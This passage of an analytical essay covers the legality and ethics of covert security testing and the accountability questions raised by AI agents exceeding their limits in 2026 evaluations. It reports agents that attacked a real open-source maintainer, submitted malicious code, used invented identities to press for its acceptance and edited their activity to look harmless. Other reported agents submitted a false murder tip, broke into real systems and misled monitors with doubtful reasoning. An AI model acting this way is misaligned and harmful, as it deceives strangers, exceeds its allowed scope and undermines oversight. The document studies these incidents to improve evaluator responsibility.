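The risk rises sharply when the tester is paid. Xiao and colleagues noted that courts disagreed about whether it was fraud to deceive someone who got what they had paid for but would have refused the deal if they had known the truth. Two months after they presented their paper, the Supreme Court largely settled the question for federal wire fraud in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). Someone who lies to win a contract can be guilty even if they didn't intend to cause the other side a financial loss. The researcher who used a false name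 to get a paid contract at Tarn, the invented software company, could no longer defend herself by showing that she had done the work well.

Forged identity documents are much riskier than an invented name on an email. One court let a racketeering claim go ahead against an advocacy group that had used a fake ID to get into a Planned Parenthood conference.

The constitutional right to free speech gives researchers some protection. A federal court has recognised their interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites". In a case about undercover investigations of farms, an appeals court struck down Idaho's ban on lying to enter a food production facility but upheld its ban on lying to get a job there. By analogy, a tester who uses a false name to submit a patch is in a better legal position than one who does so to get hired.

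Permission removes most of these risks if the tester gets it honestly and in writing. Xiao and colleagues' other main suggestion is to avoid obtaining anything of value. They recommend designing the test so that the researcher learns only whether the system would have let them in, and paying the normal price for any paid service. A tester who withdraws a pull request as soon as a reviewer approves it comes close to following this advice. Silverfort, which collected usernames and company domains, would find it harder to argue that it obtained nothing of value.

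They also point out that the same legal risk is more serious for some people than for others. A foreign graduate student convicted of fraud could lose their visa, while a tenured professor has much more protection. A supervisor who designs a covert test should consider this difference when deciding whose name will be on the emails.

### Terms of service and bystanders

Most online services have terms that forbid the kind of deception a covert test needs. A tester who breaks them can be sued, but if the tester did no serious harm to the service, the damages are often close to zero.

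Losing access can be a worse penalty. Meta suspended the accounts of Laura Edelson and other New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Researchers in this position can do little, because they have hardly any legal right to be on a platform. The kernel project's ban on the University of Minnesota similarly cut off access, including for people there who had nothing to do with the study.

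Bystanders have their own legal claims. A clinic that lost a day's work because Tarn shut down the booking system in response to an imitation data theft could sue the tester for negligence. It would generally have to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, so the clinic might fail. A patient who became seriously ill because of a missed appointment would have a stronger case. Arguing that the program was inert would not help the tester much if a shutdown was the obvious response to it.

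| What the outsider does | Main legal risk in the United States | Does it help that the exploit is inert? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a flawed patch under an invented name | A fraud claim, if the lie obtains money, property or company secrets | A little. Fraud depends on the lie and what it obtains. |
| Publishes a skill that sends data back from users' computers | Unauthorised access, and claims by users | Partly. It limits the damage but does not undo the access. |
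| Adds code using someone else's password | Unauthorised access | Hardly at all |
| Takes a paid job under a false name | Wire fraud | No |
| Uploads a fake package against a registry's terms | Losing the account | Only if the terms ban harmful uploads but allow deceptive ones |

### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, design the work to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge.

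A covert tester should be careful about relying on this. The word "solely" is a problem for a company that runs a test partly to advertise its product. Demanding money from the owner is a clearer problem, since the department gives extortion as its example of bad faith. A study of how carefully people review code may not count as testing a security flaw.

The policy also covers only federal prosecutors' charges under the CFAA. It does not stop a federal prosecutor from bringing a wire fraud charge, or a state prosecutor from using state law. A 2022 legal note on JD Supra explains that the policy does not affect civil claims under the CFAA either. The department can change the policy without asking Congress. It has since moved the announcement to its archive, which does not in itself cancel the policy.

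### Safe harbours for AI research

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. In a 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues asked the leading AI companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed the companies' rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and not to suspend the accounts of people who did such research.

The promise about accounts matters because researchers can't study most leading models without an account. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. From conversations with others in the field, they concluded that some people were choosing safer topics as a result, or sharing their most sensitive findings only with friends. They suggested that a company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who counts as a researcher,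 so that it wouldn't choose its own critics, or could offer a transparent way to appeal.

Companies have since adopted parts of this, mostly on their own terms. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for certain ways of getting around its models' safeguards, at first by invitation. OpenAI ran a similar programme for biological risks in 2025, but applicants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to their terms of service. The safe harbour covers only AI systems they own or control.

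These arrangements were made for people who probe a finished model, and they offer little protection to someone who wants to test the company's staff. A researcher who asks a chatbot forbidden questions may well be protected, but one who slips doctored samples into the company's training data to see whether staff notice probably is not. Bounty programmes commonly forbid participants to trick employees.

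### What Birsan's permission covered

The security researcher Alex Birsan showed how much an outsider can do with indirect permission. He uploaded packages to public software registries under names that large companies used for their own internal code, and some of the companies' build systems installed his packages by mistake. In *Dependency Confusion* (2021), his account of the tests, Birsan reported that his code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal. The code sent him the username, computer name and folder path from each installation.

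Birsan wrote that every organisation he targeted had permitted security testing, either through a public bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) or through a private agreement. The organisations had not approved this particular test and did not know it was coming. This is a good arrangement for covert testing, because the owner authorises surprise tests in advance and the outsider chooses when and how to test. The companies seem to have been happy with it, since they paid him a total of more than $130,000.

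But the companies could give permission only for themselves. The registries hosted the fake packages, and two of them, PyPI and RubyGems, depend heavily on non-profits and volunteers. Within days of Birsan's article, the security company Sonatype counted more than 275 copycat packages on a third registry, npm. Apple and PayPal could not agree on a registry's behalf to clean up after imitators. The employees whose usernames Birsan received had not given permission either. Because the packages were public, a company with no bounty programme could also have installed one by accident if it used the same package name.

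Birsan's data collection is easier to defend than Silverfort's, although they collected similar data. Birsan needed enough detail to tell each company which of its machines had run his code, and the companies had invited people to find such problems. The strangers who installed Silverfort's skill had given it no such invitation.

Bounties also come with conditions. Xiao and colleagues warn that these may include secrecy or a long delay before publication, and that a researcher who breaks them will find it much harder to rely on the bounty's permission. Many small open-source projects have no bounty programme, so a tester who wants to study volunteer reviewers will usually have to ask them for permission.

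### The law in late 2026

**United States.** American researchers still depend mainly on court rulings and the restraint of prosecutors. How the CFAA applies to attacks on AI models remains unsettled. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills on advanced AI and finds no safe harbour for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate developers, but they could affect research indirectly. Michigan's bill, for example, would have large developers plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might respond by blocking honest testers along with criminals.

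**United Kingdom.** The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime even if it causes no damage, and it has no defence for research. The CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* reports that in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one. The King's Speech of May 2026 included plans to amend the Act.

People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would be very narrow (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, 2026). It would cover only scanning internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. They would also have to be British nationals, hold a particular accreditation that only about 300 people have, and do the work themselves. The plans did not address whether an AI agent's work would count.

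None of this would protect someone who plants an exploit, because planting an exploit is not scanning. The reform is also unlikely to arrive soon. In *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, Poireault (2026) quotes a senior police officer who expected new powers to restrict suspected hackers, another part of the package, in late 2027 or early 2028.

A careful tester is less likely to commit the Act's most serious offence. It requires an unauthorised act that causes serious damage or creates a significant risk of it, by someone who intends that damage or is reckless about it. In July 2026 a London court jailed two men for five and a half years each for this offence, over an attack on the city's transport authority. Planting an inert exploit should fall well short of the offence. A tester who plants an exploit in a hospital's software without checking whether it is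 inert faces a greater legal risk.

**European Union.** The EU has no single rule that protects researchers. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to a system without right when it gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The later NIS2 directive requires each country to appoint a body to coordinate vulnerability reporting. It also encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers, but leaves legal protection to national law.

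Some countries have gone further. Since 2023 Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, if they have no fraudulent intent, do no more than necessary, report quickly, and don't publish without the national cybersecurity agency's consent. Portugal introduced a similar exemption in December 2025, but it excludes phishing, other social engineering and the use of malware. A researcher who finds an open database may be safe there, but one who fools a reviewer with a false name and a planted flaw probably isn't. Legislators have generally been much more willing to protect people who look for flaws in computers than people who deceive other people.

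### Lawful but wrong, and the reverse

The Minnesota study may well have been lawful, since it is hard to identify any property the researchers obtained by deception. Their most legally doubtful act was signing the project's legal statement under invented names. But even if a court had cleared the researchers of any wrongdoing, the kernel developers' complaints about wasted time and the late debriefing would still have been fair.

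An act can also be illegal without clearly wronging anyone. A British researcher whose company works with the police told The Record about entering a criminal's computer network during an investigation, which is illegal in the United Kingdom. When the researcher raised this with a senior officer, the officer said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. If the researcher took only what the investigation needed and harmed no one else, it is hard to say who was wronged. Still, the officer's reassurance would be of limited use to a company that has to buy insurance or tell its staff what they may do.

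## Who answers for a test when an AI agent exceeds its limits?

In July 2026 an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer was in much the same position as the Linux developers who received the Minnesota patches, except that nobody had decided to test the maintainer. The agent was in an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and its task was to attack a simulated network.

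An AI agent can't compensate a stranger for a wasted evening, so any responsibility for what it did must fall on the people who ran it, the company that built it, or both.

### A test that reached a real maintainer

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which agents try to reach a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of those runs, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

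In the worst run, the agent searched the internet and found a public project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The agent submitted malicious code to the project, used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and sent messages directly to people. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

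The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on "human vigilance".

AISI gives several causes. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. Some misconfigured task prompts wrongly implied that no solution existed within the limits, although agents also exceeded the limits in other runs with correct instructions. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models that developers had trained to behave as intended.

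The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties and published its report on 4 August.

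AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most testing.

It also promised an outside review by METR, the independent evaluation group. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of the incident, says that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR. METR doesn't seem to have published its findings yet. It reported faster on another incident that July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Until METR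 reports on AISI's incident, most of what the public knows about it comes from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model.

### A false tip about a murder

The AISI agents had instructions to attack something, but in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites while doing more ordinary work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four types, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

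On 18 July, Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form as though it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

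This accidentally tested the site's filter, which passed. But the police had good reason to object, since a false tip that got through could have sent a detective to ask a grieving family baseless questions. They didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

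Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures worked. It also thought clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures. Someone without AI expertise could have foreseen the Philadelphia case, because anyone who sends a form-filling program to random web pages should expect some of the forms to go to the police, a hospital or a charity.

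### Carelessness and deceit

The Minnesota researchers chose false names and meant the maintainers to believe them. Nobody at AISI meant to mislead the open-source maintainer, and staff there probably didn't know this person existed before the alert. AISI calls the agent's behaviour deception, which seems fair because the agent invented people to endorse malicious code, but the staff's own fault is closer to negligence.

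While it was happening, it made no difference to the maintainer whether a researcher had intended the deception. The maintainer still had to examine the code, deal with pressure from people who didn't exist, and decide whether to trust the next stranger. The intent may matter more afterwards, because many people would rather learn that they were affected by somebody's mistake than that a researcher had chosen to deceive them.

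Negligence is usually the lesser wrong, but an accidental test can be more dangerous than a deliberate one. A careful deliberate tester disables the exploit, keeps a list of what was planted, and works under rules of engagement. Nobody had disabled the agent's malicious code. There was no control team to tell the maintainer what was happening, because the people who could have done so didn't know either. The Minnesota researchers took more care in this respect, since they at least planned to withdraw their patches.

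AISI defends itself by saying that its job is to uncover this kind of behaviour before developers release more capable models. The discovery was valuable, but that doesn't show that a stranger had to be involved. Järviniemi and colleagues later built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent could attack people unconnected with its task, and ran eight models through them without contacting anyone. AISI might not have thought of building those scenarios without the incident, but this doesn't justify the original set-up.

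### What evaluators owe to outsiders

**Foresight.** Before each test, an evaluator should ask whom the agent could reach outside the test, and ask again when a more capable model becomes available. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given open access and disabled filters. That is easier to say afterwards, and AISI had some reason to rely on the models' training. Still, AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to limit the agents but didn't do so here.

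Järviniemi and colleagues tested how well it works to tell an agent not to attack real people by resuming the July run in a simulation. The agent, Mythos 5, relied on a summary of its earlier work, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. It continued the attack in every sample they observed, though when they asked it directly, it often said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

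The researchers then added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", but Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true failure rate could be from about 4% to 30% by the Wilson method. A written prohibition therefore helps a great deal, but not enough to protect third parties. The researchers note that such an instruction would normally appear in the prompt, where it might work better.

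Monitoring has a similar weakness if the monitor accepts the agent's reasons without checking them. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. It cited, for example, a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in the project, though many human developers also have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a separate incident because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look legitimate. A network block doesn't depend on what the agent says about its targets. AISI (2026) wrote in October that a test environment has to prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

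Blocks can fail as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and there was. An evaluator should therefore check the block from inside the test environment before starting, then monitor it for failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a tool for this monitoring. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access, the tool stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

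**Prompt notice.** How soon outsiders learn what happened depends largely on how soon the evaluator looks.

| Case | When it happened | When those affected learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux patches | August 2020 | April 2021 | About eight months |
| Claude's earliest known break-in | January 2026 | August or September 2026 | At least six months |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 81 days |
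| AISI's agents | 25 to 28 July 2026 | By 4 August 2026 | Ten days at most |

The Minnesota researchers chose to keep quiet, whereas Anthropic's worst delay came from an incomplete search. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs that had also had internet access, and it found the January break-in only in August, while collecting material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but Anthropic's experience is a good reason to treat any first scan with caution.

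Not knowing is no excuse if the evaluator could have found out by reading its own logs. The evaluator also shouldn't wait for a complete explanation before contacting the maintainer, who can use a short message on the first day saying that the contributors are fake, the code is dangerous, and whom to call. Anthropic left the organisations unnamed in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is reasonable as long as the organisations themselves have the details.

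AISI and GitHub removed the agent's material, which was clearly necessary. It would also be right to offer the maintainer a full record before removal, since the public discussion may be the only evidence of what the fake accounts said. AISI let only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic see the unredacted transcripts, which gives the people in them some privacy.

Cleaning up after an agent doesn't compensate people for the time they lost. AISI's report doesn't mention paying the maintainer. A volunteer might prefer something else, such as a few days of a security engineer's help with the project, so the evaluator should ask. Either would cost AISI very little, and an organisation that has to compensate people for its agents' intrusions has one more reason to prevent them.

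### Which organisation is responsible?

AISI designed the test, gave the agents internet access and ran them, so it should answer first for what they did to the maintainer. Anthropic shares the responsibility, particularly for fixing the model, because it supplied one that would attack strangers and let AISI test it without the usual filters.

The division of responsibility is less clear when a company hires someone else to build the test. The same outside partner built all four evaluations in which Claude broke into real systems. The contract between Anthropic and that partner should settle which of them ought to have caught the misconfiguration, and the owners of those systems shouldn't have to resolve that question before they get help. Whoever ran the agent should deal with the owners and recover the cost from the partner if the partner was at fault.

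Developers can also set conditions before they hand over a model. OpenAI said it would review how outside testers ask for internet access and when they must stop a test, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. The statement followed the AISI incident and another at the testing company Irregular, where misconfigured access let OpenAI's models exploit a real website.

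American law may eventually make some of this compulsory. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told senators in September that victims might already be able to sue for negligence or over a defective product. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act. For agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, Ohm suggested strict liability, a principle Senator Josh Hawley described as "if you break it, you pay for it." Strict liability doesn't require proof of fault.

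LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy planned a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others. An advocacy group has also sued OpenAI over Hugging Face, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

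None of this would help the maintainer much. The agent never got into the project and nothing broke, so the maintainer has little to sue over. For people in that position, the duties to give notice and make repairs will mostly remain moral ones.

### Does "we did not intend it" still excuse?

An evaluator who didn't intend to deceive anyone can still be negligent if they should have expected what happened. What evaluators should have expected changed during the summer of 2026. The Philadelphia tip, the AISI incident and the one at Irregular all happened before Anthropic published its first three cases on 30 July, so that disclosure couldn't have warned anyone involved. An evaluator who gave a similar agent internet access in September couldn't use that excuse.

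The numbers are high enough to make a repeat likely. If each run of Mythos 5 in AISI's original set-up had a nine in 43 chance of an unsanctioned action, five more runs would have had about a 69% chance of producing at least one:

1 − (34/43)^5 ≈ 0.69

This is only a rough guide because it treats the runs as independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the first failure may have made others more likely. That is another reason to stop all the runs after one incident, as AISI did.

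Models behave differently when they recognise a simulation, so other evaluators might argue that they still need the live internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it was too aware of being in a simulation, and they found that models which suspected a test of their alignment generally didn't attack. A simulation could therefore make a dangerous model look safe. But much of the internet access that AISI wanted was for downloading tools, and an evaluator can allow downloads without letting the agent write to strangers.

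If an experiment needs an agent to approach a human reviewer, the evaluator should find a project willing to receive it and give somebody there the power to stop the test. An evaluator who instead releases the agent and hopes it stays on task has accepted a known risk to strangers. That is closer to recklessness than to an accident, and a maintainer would find it hard to distinguish from a deliberate covert test.

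## Is it ever right to test without the owner's permission?

AISI never meant to test the open-source maintainer whom its agent attacked. Other testers have deliberately tested pipelines without the owner's permission, as the Minnesota researchers did with Linux, and as Autoscience and Intology did with the workshops that received their AI-written papers. Defenders of such tests usually argue that attackers don't ask for permission, that owners may prefer not to know, that the public bears the risk, or that a demonstration persuades people who would ignore a warning.

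### Why testers don't ask

An owner who agrees to a test can also shape it. Tarn, the invented software company, might exclude the component it is most worried about, or schedule the test for a quiet week. Xiao and colleagues generally favour getting permission, but they warn that a company may steer research it cooperates with. Attackers don't follow such limits, so testing within them may make the checks look better than they are.

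That is a good reason to negotiate hard and to publish a list of whatever the owner excluded. It hardly justifies testing without permission, because a test can have the owner's approval and still be secret from staff. European banks keep their tests secret from staff for months with their boards' approval.

Owners' reluctance to be tested is a harder problem. A company that commissions a test and does badly has to pay for repairs, and it can no longer say it didn't know about the flaws. The sociologist Albert Reiss considered a similar problem in an essay for the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, published in the *Appendix to Belmont Report*. In his example, a police chief won't let researchers interview officers about police work, but the officers are willing to talk off duty. Reiss thought the researchers didn't need the chief's consent, because powerful people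 should not ordinarily be able to block an inquiry that others have agreed to.

By the same reasoning, if Tarn's chief technology officer turned a researcher away, the researcher could still recruit Tarn's engineers for a study in their own time. But Reiss set aside the chief's consent only because the officers had given theirs, and a covert tester who asks nobody has no one's consent. The owner may also have a sensible reason to refuse that the tester won't learn without asking, such as half of its reviewers being on leave.

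If Tarn's checks fail, the clinics and their patients may suffer more than Tarn's managers, so it seems wrong for the managers alone to decide whether anyone may test the checks. Health inspectors don't need a restaurant's invitation. But they have a legal mandate, answer to somebody for mistakes, and don't introduce the hazards they look for. The risk to the public is a good reason for regulators to require tests, as they do of European banks. It is a much weaker reason for outsiders to test without a mandate, because the same patients would bear the risk if a planted flaw escaped.

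Demonstrations do change minds. In April 2021 a security researcher on the blog Errata Security called the Linux study both useful and unethical. The researcher admitted that even an expert might not spot the flaws in the patches immediately, promised to be more vigilant, and thought it wise to review pull requests already accepted. But reading the patches made this impression, and anyone could have read them in the paper without a maintainer receiving them.

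A live test is most useful when an owner insists that its reviewers would have caught the flaw, because an example on paper can't disprove that. Testing a replica of the pipeline or checking the owner's records might settle the question. If the owner won't cooperate with either, the tester may be right that the only way to find out is to plant a flaw in the live pipeline.

### Using people without their agreement

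The psychologist Diana Baumrind was an early critic of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. *Shock Treatment*, which re-examines that research, quotes her complaint about the "indignities" Milgram's subjects had suffered. Milgram answered with a survey in which most of them said they were glad to have taken part.

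In her essay for the national commission, Baumrind wrote that deception in research rules out informed consent and "cannot be justified today". Xiao and colleagues cite a later paper of hers as an example of the view that deception can never be justified. The essay is less absolute. If researchers could show that a socially useful aim was almost certainly out of reach without deceit, she expected most of the community to consent to a controlled use of it. She would not consent to such methods or use them herself, but she wouldn't prohibit them. She objected to the loss of people's right to decide for themselves, which deception so often causes.

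She also thought that researchers resorted to deception too quickly. One of her graduate students planned a game in which nine-year-olds would believe they were always playing another child, although a computer would play many of the rounds. Baumrind refused to go along with this, so the student instead told the children that their partner would sometimes be a computer, without saying when. The computer played the first 125 of 200 rounds, and the results were consistent with those of colleagues who had lied. Telling code reviewers that some changes will be planted, but not which ones, is a similar approach.

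Testers can reply that many people don't mind being deceived, though some might. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* cites research in which about 70% of university students took a broadly utilitarian view of infringing participants' rights, while about 30% might be offended. The doctors and patients interviewed for *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* generally didn't consider deception unacceptable in itself, but they couldn't agree on any of the designs the researchers described. If volunteer reviewers resemble those students, a tester who deceives 20 reviewers should expect to offend about six, without knowing beforehand who they will be.

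Making amends later doesn't replace the owner's permission. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, argues that people have a right not to be deceived, and that compensation, apology and debriefing can't undo a violation of it. Taking someone's money without permission is stealing, even if the victim later forgives the thief. An apology planned before the deception is also hard to believe. Um accepts that more important considerations, such as saving an innocent life, can override the right, but few tests of code review are that urgent.

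### Agreeing to be misled

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, propose "authorized deception", which lets people choose whether to join a study that will involve deception. Before joining, they read that the investigators have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent ethics committee has found the account of the main risks accurate, and that they will get an explanation at the end. The permission comes from each participant, not from a pipeline owner. The proposal goes a little further than most standing consent, because people learn that researchers will deceive participants, not just that they might.

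Two older experiments suggest that warning people about possible deception need not spoil the results. In one, students waited for painful shocks that never came, and those who had heard that psychologists occasionally deceive people were just as anxious as the rest. In the other, 68 students judged who was responsible in a rape case after researchers had told some of them the wrong verdict. A warning that they might be misinformed made no difference. Miller and colleagues admit that psychology students may expect deception even without a warning.

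Asking people beforehand to accept deception can be awkward. In *Deceiving subjects*, a researcher named Rhodewalt describes having to tell people to go ahead only if they were the kind of person who didn't mind being deceived. Some will presumably decline. Miller and colleagues persuasively argue that if people stay away once they know about the deception, they evidently don't want it, which makes deceiving them in secret harder to defend.

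Wendler and Miller have also suggested that researchers should never hide anything that would affect people's willingness to take part. Um objects that researchers can only guess what that is, and that even a reasonable guess may be wrong. For example, a maintainer might forgive a fake patch from a student but not one from a company looking for publicity.

If the owner of an open-source project is unwilling to allow a test, a researcher can copy the public code, recruit maintainers who agree in advance to be misled, and run the test in the copy. Such agreement isn't enough for a test on the live project, because reviewers can volunteer their own time but can't consent on the owner's behalf to letting a flawed change near the next release.

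### Who decides, and who loses trust

A tester who doesn't ask permission decides alone that the test is worthwhile and safe. The Minnesota researchers misread one of their own patches, so that judgment isn't always reliable. The risk of a harmful test also grows with the number of people who can make this decision alone. Suppose ten researchers independently consider a test that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to run it. If any of them may go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

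The owner is hardly impartial either, since it would be deciding whether anyone may look for its mistakes. This is a reason to give the decision to a third party rather than leave it to the tester.

Deception also affects people who had no part in it. *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?* reports McLeod's objection that deceptive experiments can lead people to distrust psychologists in general. Honest contributors from the University of Minnesota faced similar distrust after the Linux study.

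Testers sometimes answer that the trust was misplaced and that the project is better off without it. They are partly right, because a project shouldn't accept whatever a polite stranger sends. But a covert test makes reviewers suspicious of everyone who resembles the tester, including honest newcomers, without helping reviewers tell who is honest.

The Errata Security post, written by someone who regularly scans every device on the internet without permission, argues that there is a good chance that anything researchers have to lie about is unethical. The first of those scans came with a public announcement of who was running it. As a general rule this is too strict, since it would cast suspicion even on a bank's authorised test. It is useful advice for outsiders, though, because it separates testing without permission from lying about it, which they often do together. Testing a system openly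 may annoy its owner, but it doesn't leave reviewers unsure whom to believe.

Another danger is that attackers will claim to be researchers if projects start to excuse researchers who plant flaws. Outsiders may find that claim as hard to check as the Amazon Q hacker's. Filing a dated plan with a third party would help, but an attacker could file one too and mention it only after being caught. The third party should therefore send the plan to the owner on a fixed date, whatever has happened by then.

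### When benefits and rights conflict

People can agree on all the facts of a covert test and still disagree about whether it was right. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) show how this happens with invented dilemmas. In one, researchers find a flaw in a medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody can repair the flaw, and nobody will ever exploit it. Patients who hear about it may refuse or remove a device that would have given them ten more years of life.

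Consequence-based reasoning is based on the best overall result, so it favours keeping quiet. Rights-based reasoning starts from what people owe each other and favours telling the patients, who are entitled to make an informed choice even if most of them would rather not know.

A test of a volunteer project can divide people in the same way. Suppose five maintainers would each lose an evening to the test, but it would lead to a repair that protects a thousand clinics. Someone who weighs harms against benefits will probably approve. A follower of Immanuel Kant will object that the tester has used five people merely as a means, and doubling the number of clinics won't answer that objection. The security researchers who co-wrote the paper have repeatedly seen conference committees fail to agree on whether a study was ethical. They think such disputes are harder to resolve when members don't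 realise that they are using different frameworks.

People who care only about consequences needn't approve of every test that looks beneficial. They can judge a single test by its results, or ask which rule would have the best results if everyone followed it. One careful study might do some good, but a rule allowing every researcher to run one could overwhelm a small project with fake patches.

They also have to decide whether to judge an act by its actual results or its likely ones. In another of the dilemmas, researchers scan the internet for a publication, knowing that they may crash other people's machines, and nothing crashes. They did nothing wrong if only the actual results count, but they may well have if the likely results count. Likely results are the better guide for testers, who have to decide before they know what will happen. By that standard, the Minnesota researchers get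 no credit for the patch that turned out to be valid.

Kohno and colleagues don't say which ethical framework is correct, but they warn researchers not to use one to justify a decision they have already made. A researcher who appeals to the greater good when planting a flaw in a project, then to academic freedom when its maintainers complain, is probably doing this.

### Does deceiving a machine wrong anyone?

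*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) uses "deception" to mean intentionally giving "another person" a false belief, or keeping them from a true one. By this definition, a tester who feeds false information to a program has not yet deceived anyone, though by Xiao and colleagues' broader definition the tester has. Whether a person ends up relying on the false information matters more than which definition is used.

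Xiao and colleagues describe two studies that illustrate the difference. In one, researchers created eight fake Twitter accounts to see what the site's algorithm would show them. In the other, researchers used 102 automated accounts to connect with more than 8,000 real Facebook users, who didn't know the accounts were fake. Both studies used accounts with no real person behind them, but only the Facebook study misled thousands of people. Xiao and colleagues think that researchers should debrief people in studies like the Facebook one, and that an ethics board should ideally review the plan.

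The same distinction applies to Tarn's AI reviewer. A tester who runs a copy of it at home and feeds it flawed code deceives nobody. If the tester sends the code to Tarn and withdraws it before any person looks, Tarn can still complain that someone used its computers without permission, but nobody at Tarn has formed a false belief. That happens only if the code stays in the queue until an engineer relies on the AI reviewer not having flagged a problem.

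Withdrawing the code may not be enough, because automated systems keep records. The AI reviewer's monthly figures might include the fake request, and a manager might use those figures to decide how many human reviewers Tarn needs. A tester who wants to deceive only the machine therefore has to tell Tarn afterwards which records are false.

### Three conditions and four cases

Xiao and colleagues think that researchers in computer security may deceive people if three conditions hold:

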